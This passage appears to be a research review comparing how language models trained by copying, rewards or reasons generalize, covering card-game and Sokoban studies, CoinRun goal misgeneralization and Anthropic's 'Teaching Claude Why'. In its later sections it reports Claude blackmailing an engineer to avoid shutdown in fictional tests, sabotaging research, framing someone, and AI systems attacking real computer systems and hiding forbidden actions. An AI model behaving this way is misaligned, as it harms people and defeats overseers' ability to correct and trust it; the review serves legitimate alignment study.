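*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) is closer to the question of how an agent must represent its goal. It proves that a summary of the goal can be enough to calculate how well the agent can expect to do, but not enough to choose an action. For example, an agent in the middle of a corridor may have to reach either the left end or the right end. Both ends are equally far away, so a summary that records only the distance gives the correct value for both goals, but the agent can't use it to choose a direction.

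## Do models taught by cases, by rewards or by reasons behave well in new situations?

Models trained on rewards often cope with changed rules better than models trained to copy correct answers, though much of that advantage disappears when the copied answers are varied and include worked reasoning. A model trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. In experiments at the AI company Anthropic, training on examples that explained why an action was right improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations more than training on examples that showed only the right action.

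### Copying answers or earning rewards

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model both with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or copying example answers, and with reinforcement learning (RL), then changed the rules. The model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, can also process images.

In one task, a card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a jack, an 8, a 4 and a 2, 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 is correct in training but not in the test, where one correct answer is 8 × (11 − 4 × 2). In the other task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions and then, in the test, had to answer with words like "left" and "right". Chu and colleagues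 also changed the images, testing on red cards after training on black ones, and on cities around the world after training on New York.

Both methods started from the same model, which had already copied some examples:

| Change | Before | After more copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
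| New direction words, streets as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, streets as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Copying made the model worse at every changed task, and reinforcement learning made it better. But the gains on the new card values were small, and the model still failed on about 85% of the hands. These gains also depended on letting the model try again after a program checked its answer and reported the errors. Reinforcement learning improved the score on the new card values by 6 points when the program could check ten times, but by only 0.5 points with one check.

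The checking program supplied the reward, so this experiment didn't involve a learned utility function. The model also learned by copying before it learned from rewards. When Chu and colleagues skipped the copying stage in the card game, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and reinforcement learning failed.

### Better examples to copy

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of the problem came from training prompts that never changed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their training prompts for Sokoban always called the moves up, down, left and right. When new prompts called them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the success rate of a model trained to copy correct moves fell from 98% to zero.

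To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave the model prompts with the new names but scored its moves by the old ones. It then solved 93% of the puzzles. The model could still play Sokoban, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had always been the same.

They tried two remedies. One was to vary the prompts, for instance by giving the moves random names in every Sokoban example. The other was to have the model copy worked reasoning as well as answers. These are the success rates for one of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B:

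| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, moves renamed 1 to 4 | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| Copying answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| Copying worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| Copying worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% |

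Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but hardly helped with Chu and colleagues' card rule. That rule changes the instructions and also requires arithmetic with face cards worth more than 10, a value they never had in training. Worked reasoning helped much more with this rule.

The Sokoban comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning, because the reward was for matching an expert's moves, not for solving the puzzle. In the card game, the reward was for a correct result, and copying with both remedies still did better than reinforcement learning on this rule. But with five cards instead of four, the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with reinforcement learning, at 37% compared with 23%.

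Stopping training too early can also make copying look worse than it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but little or not at all at most other things. Over eight passes, its scores on other subjects typically fell and then rose above their starting level. Its score went from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

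When Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the short written solutions, the science score rose to just 48.3%. Reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised it more, to 53.0%. They suggest that the model had picked up general habits from the reasoning, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. The model also became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would be "for educational purposes". This effect was much weaker when the model was trained without the reasoning.

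Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to unequal amounts of data as an explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage over copying. In their setup, reinforcement learning uses eight of the model's own answers to each problem, while copying usually uses one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and copying one correct answer to each problem fell short of that. Copying about 138,000 answers, as many as reinforcement learning used, closed the gap, even though about 98,000 of them were wrong. Hou and colleagues think that wrong answers may still contain useful steps. When a tenth of the answers came from a different, stronger model, copying did better than reinforcement learning.

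Their explanation is that larger datasets include more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They support it with a theorem about a very simple network and questions that each have K correct solution methods. Reinforcement learning teaches the network to use all K methods about equally, because each earns the same reward, while copying examples teaches it to use each method about as often as it appears in them. If a new problem can be solved only by a method that appears in fewer than one in K examples, the network trained by copying gets it right at most half the time.

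But the good examples in these studies depended on rewards. Most of the answers in Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from a model that they had already trained with reinforcement learning, and so did Lin and colleagues' worked reasoning. Ren and colleagues used a program to discard solutions with wrong final answers. Copying can therefore pass on what a model has learned from rewards, but someone still needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

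Some evidence also suggests that the two methods change a model differently inside. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that copying quickly adds specialised features to a model's internal representations, while reinforcement learning leaves most of the original ones in place. Disabling a small set of these features made the reinforcement-learning model worse, and amplifying them in the original model improved it on unfamiliar tasks. This may partly explain the gap. However, Lin and colleagues found that a penalty keeping the copying model close to its starting point helped less with changed instructions than varied prompts did.

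### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can train on exactly the right reward and still pursue something else when its situation changes. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

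When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies, and from a badly chosen reward, since the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same points in every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn.

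The coin is often on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can score well without seeking it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small lead may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, not from any attraction to the coin.

A little variety in training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This is surprising because those levels make little difference to the reward. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it by accident 55% of the time, it loses only 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9%, of the possible reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level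 could also find them elsewhere.

Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and they always put the cheese in the top right corner. The agent learned to go to that corner, and it kept relying on the location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal. In one game, an agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

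The CoinRun agent did learn a kind of scoring function. One part of the agent, the critic, estimated the reward still to come, and another part, the actor, chose the moves. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The actor had learned something different. When the researchers made the wall at the end permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials, past the spot the critic rated highest.

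A planner that used the true reward function in each new level would have gone for the coin. But this agent's designers used the reward only in training, and afterwards the agent followed whatever policy training had produced. A correct utility function therefore protects against bad behavior in a new situation only if the agent still uses it there.

Language models can fail in a similar way. The Sokoban model, which had learned by copying, competently followed the wrong rule when it kept using the old names for moves. Chu and colleagues also saw this failure when they applied reinforcement learning to a model that had copied examples for too long. The rewards couldn't correct the model, and it kept applying the old card values.

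### Right actions and the reasons for them

Anthropic had a related problem with its language model, Claude. Claude 4, released in 2025, generally behaved well in conversations, but in some fictional tests it did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, while in the tests Claude acted on its own, with tools such as email. They suggest that in situations the safety training didn't cover, Claude behaved like the AIs in stories from its earlier training. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

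The researchers compared several kinds of extra training by measuring the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The first kind consisted of about 10,000 cases much like the tests, in which the AI always resisted the temptation. The second used the same sort of cases, but in its replies the AI also discussed its values and what was right. To get these replies, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. In the third kind, a user had an ethical problem and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice.

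| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, right action with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Every case in the first set showed the right action, but the model improved only modestly on very similar tests. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice worked as well as the largest set of cases, though it had about one twenty-eighth as much text and was much less similar to the tests.

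To check whether the improvement went beyond the tests, Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour. The models trained on cases like the tests did not improve on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. They warn that training on cases like the tests can be risky because it can stop the tests from revealing misbehaviour without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

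Reasons may not be the whole explanation. Claude produced the advice by writing a reply and then revising it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When trained on the unrevised replies, which were also ethical advice, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the replies, but they don't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better conclusions.

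Another method used no example conversations. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well, none of them written to resemble the tests, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character the documents described.

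Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on a series of released models, starting with Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Lindsey describes recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

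The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found only that some training carries over better than other training, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Lindsey also points out that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so good written reasons are weaker evidence of what led to an action. The reasons in the advice data were explanations addressed to a user, not the model's private reasoning.

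Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large, possibly because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by fitting a single test. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, so the results are weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought to test.

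### Why a written account of values isn't a utility function

A utility function determines how any two outcomes compare. A written account of values usually gives no scores, and the reader has to work out how it applies and what to do when two values conflict. It can also contain rules about how to act that don't rank final outcomes. Some of the instructions behind Kutasov and colleagues' examples, for instance, told Claude to be honest and to leave important decisions to people.

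Reasons can be less precise than a utility function and still be a better guide to a new case. The traveller from the earlier examples might explain, "I avoid changing trains because I could miss the connection." This doesn't tell us whether the traveller would change trains to save $45, whereas a utility function with a weight of −$50 per change shows that they wouldn't. But if the second train waits for the first, we can tell from the explanation that the traveller's reason for avoiding the change no longer applies. The utility function would still subtract $50, unless it included waiting trains as a separate attribute.

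Kutasov and colleagues' experiments can show that two sets of examples with the same right actions lead to different behaviour later, depending on what comes with the actions. Good behaviour in three tests and an audit can't establish that a model has acquired a utility function, because a model that had learned rules or was imitating a well-meaning character could behave the same way.

The experiments also don't compare reasons with rewards. Nearly all of them trained the model to copy text, though the researchers report similar effects when they used the same situations for reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They did test one learned utility function, the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. When they used its scores to choose which cases to train on, the results were even worse than the drop from 22% to 15%. They think its scores were a poor measure of what an AI should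 do in such situations. But this was only one reward model, and they used it to select examples, not as a reward to maximise. A fairer test would fit a reward model to judgements based on the constitution, train Claude to maximise its scores, and compare the result with the model trained on advice.
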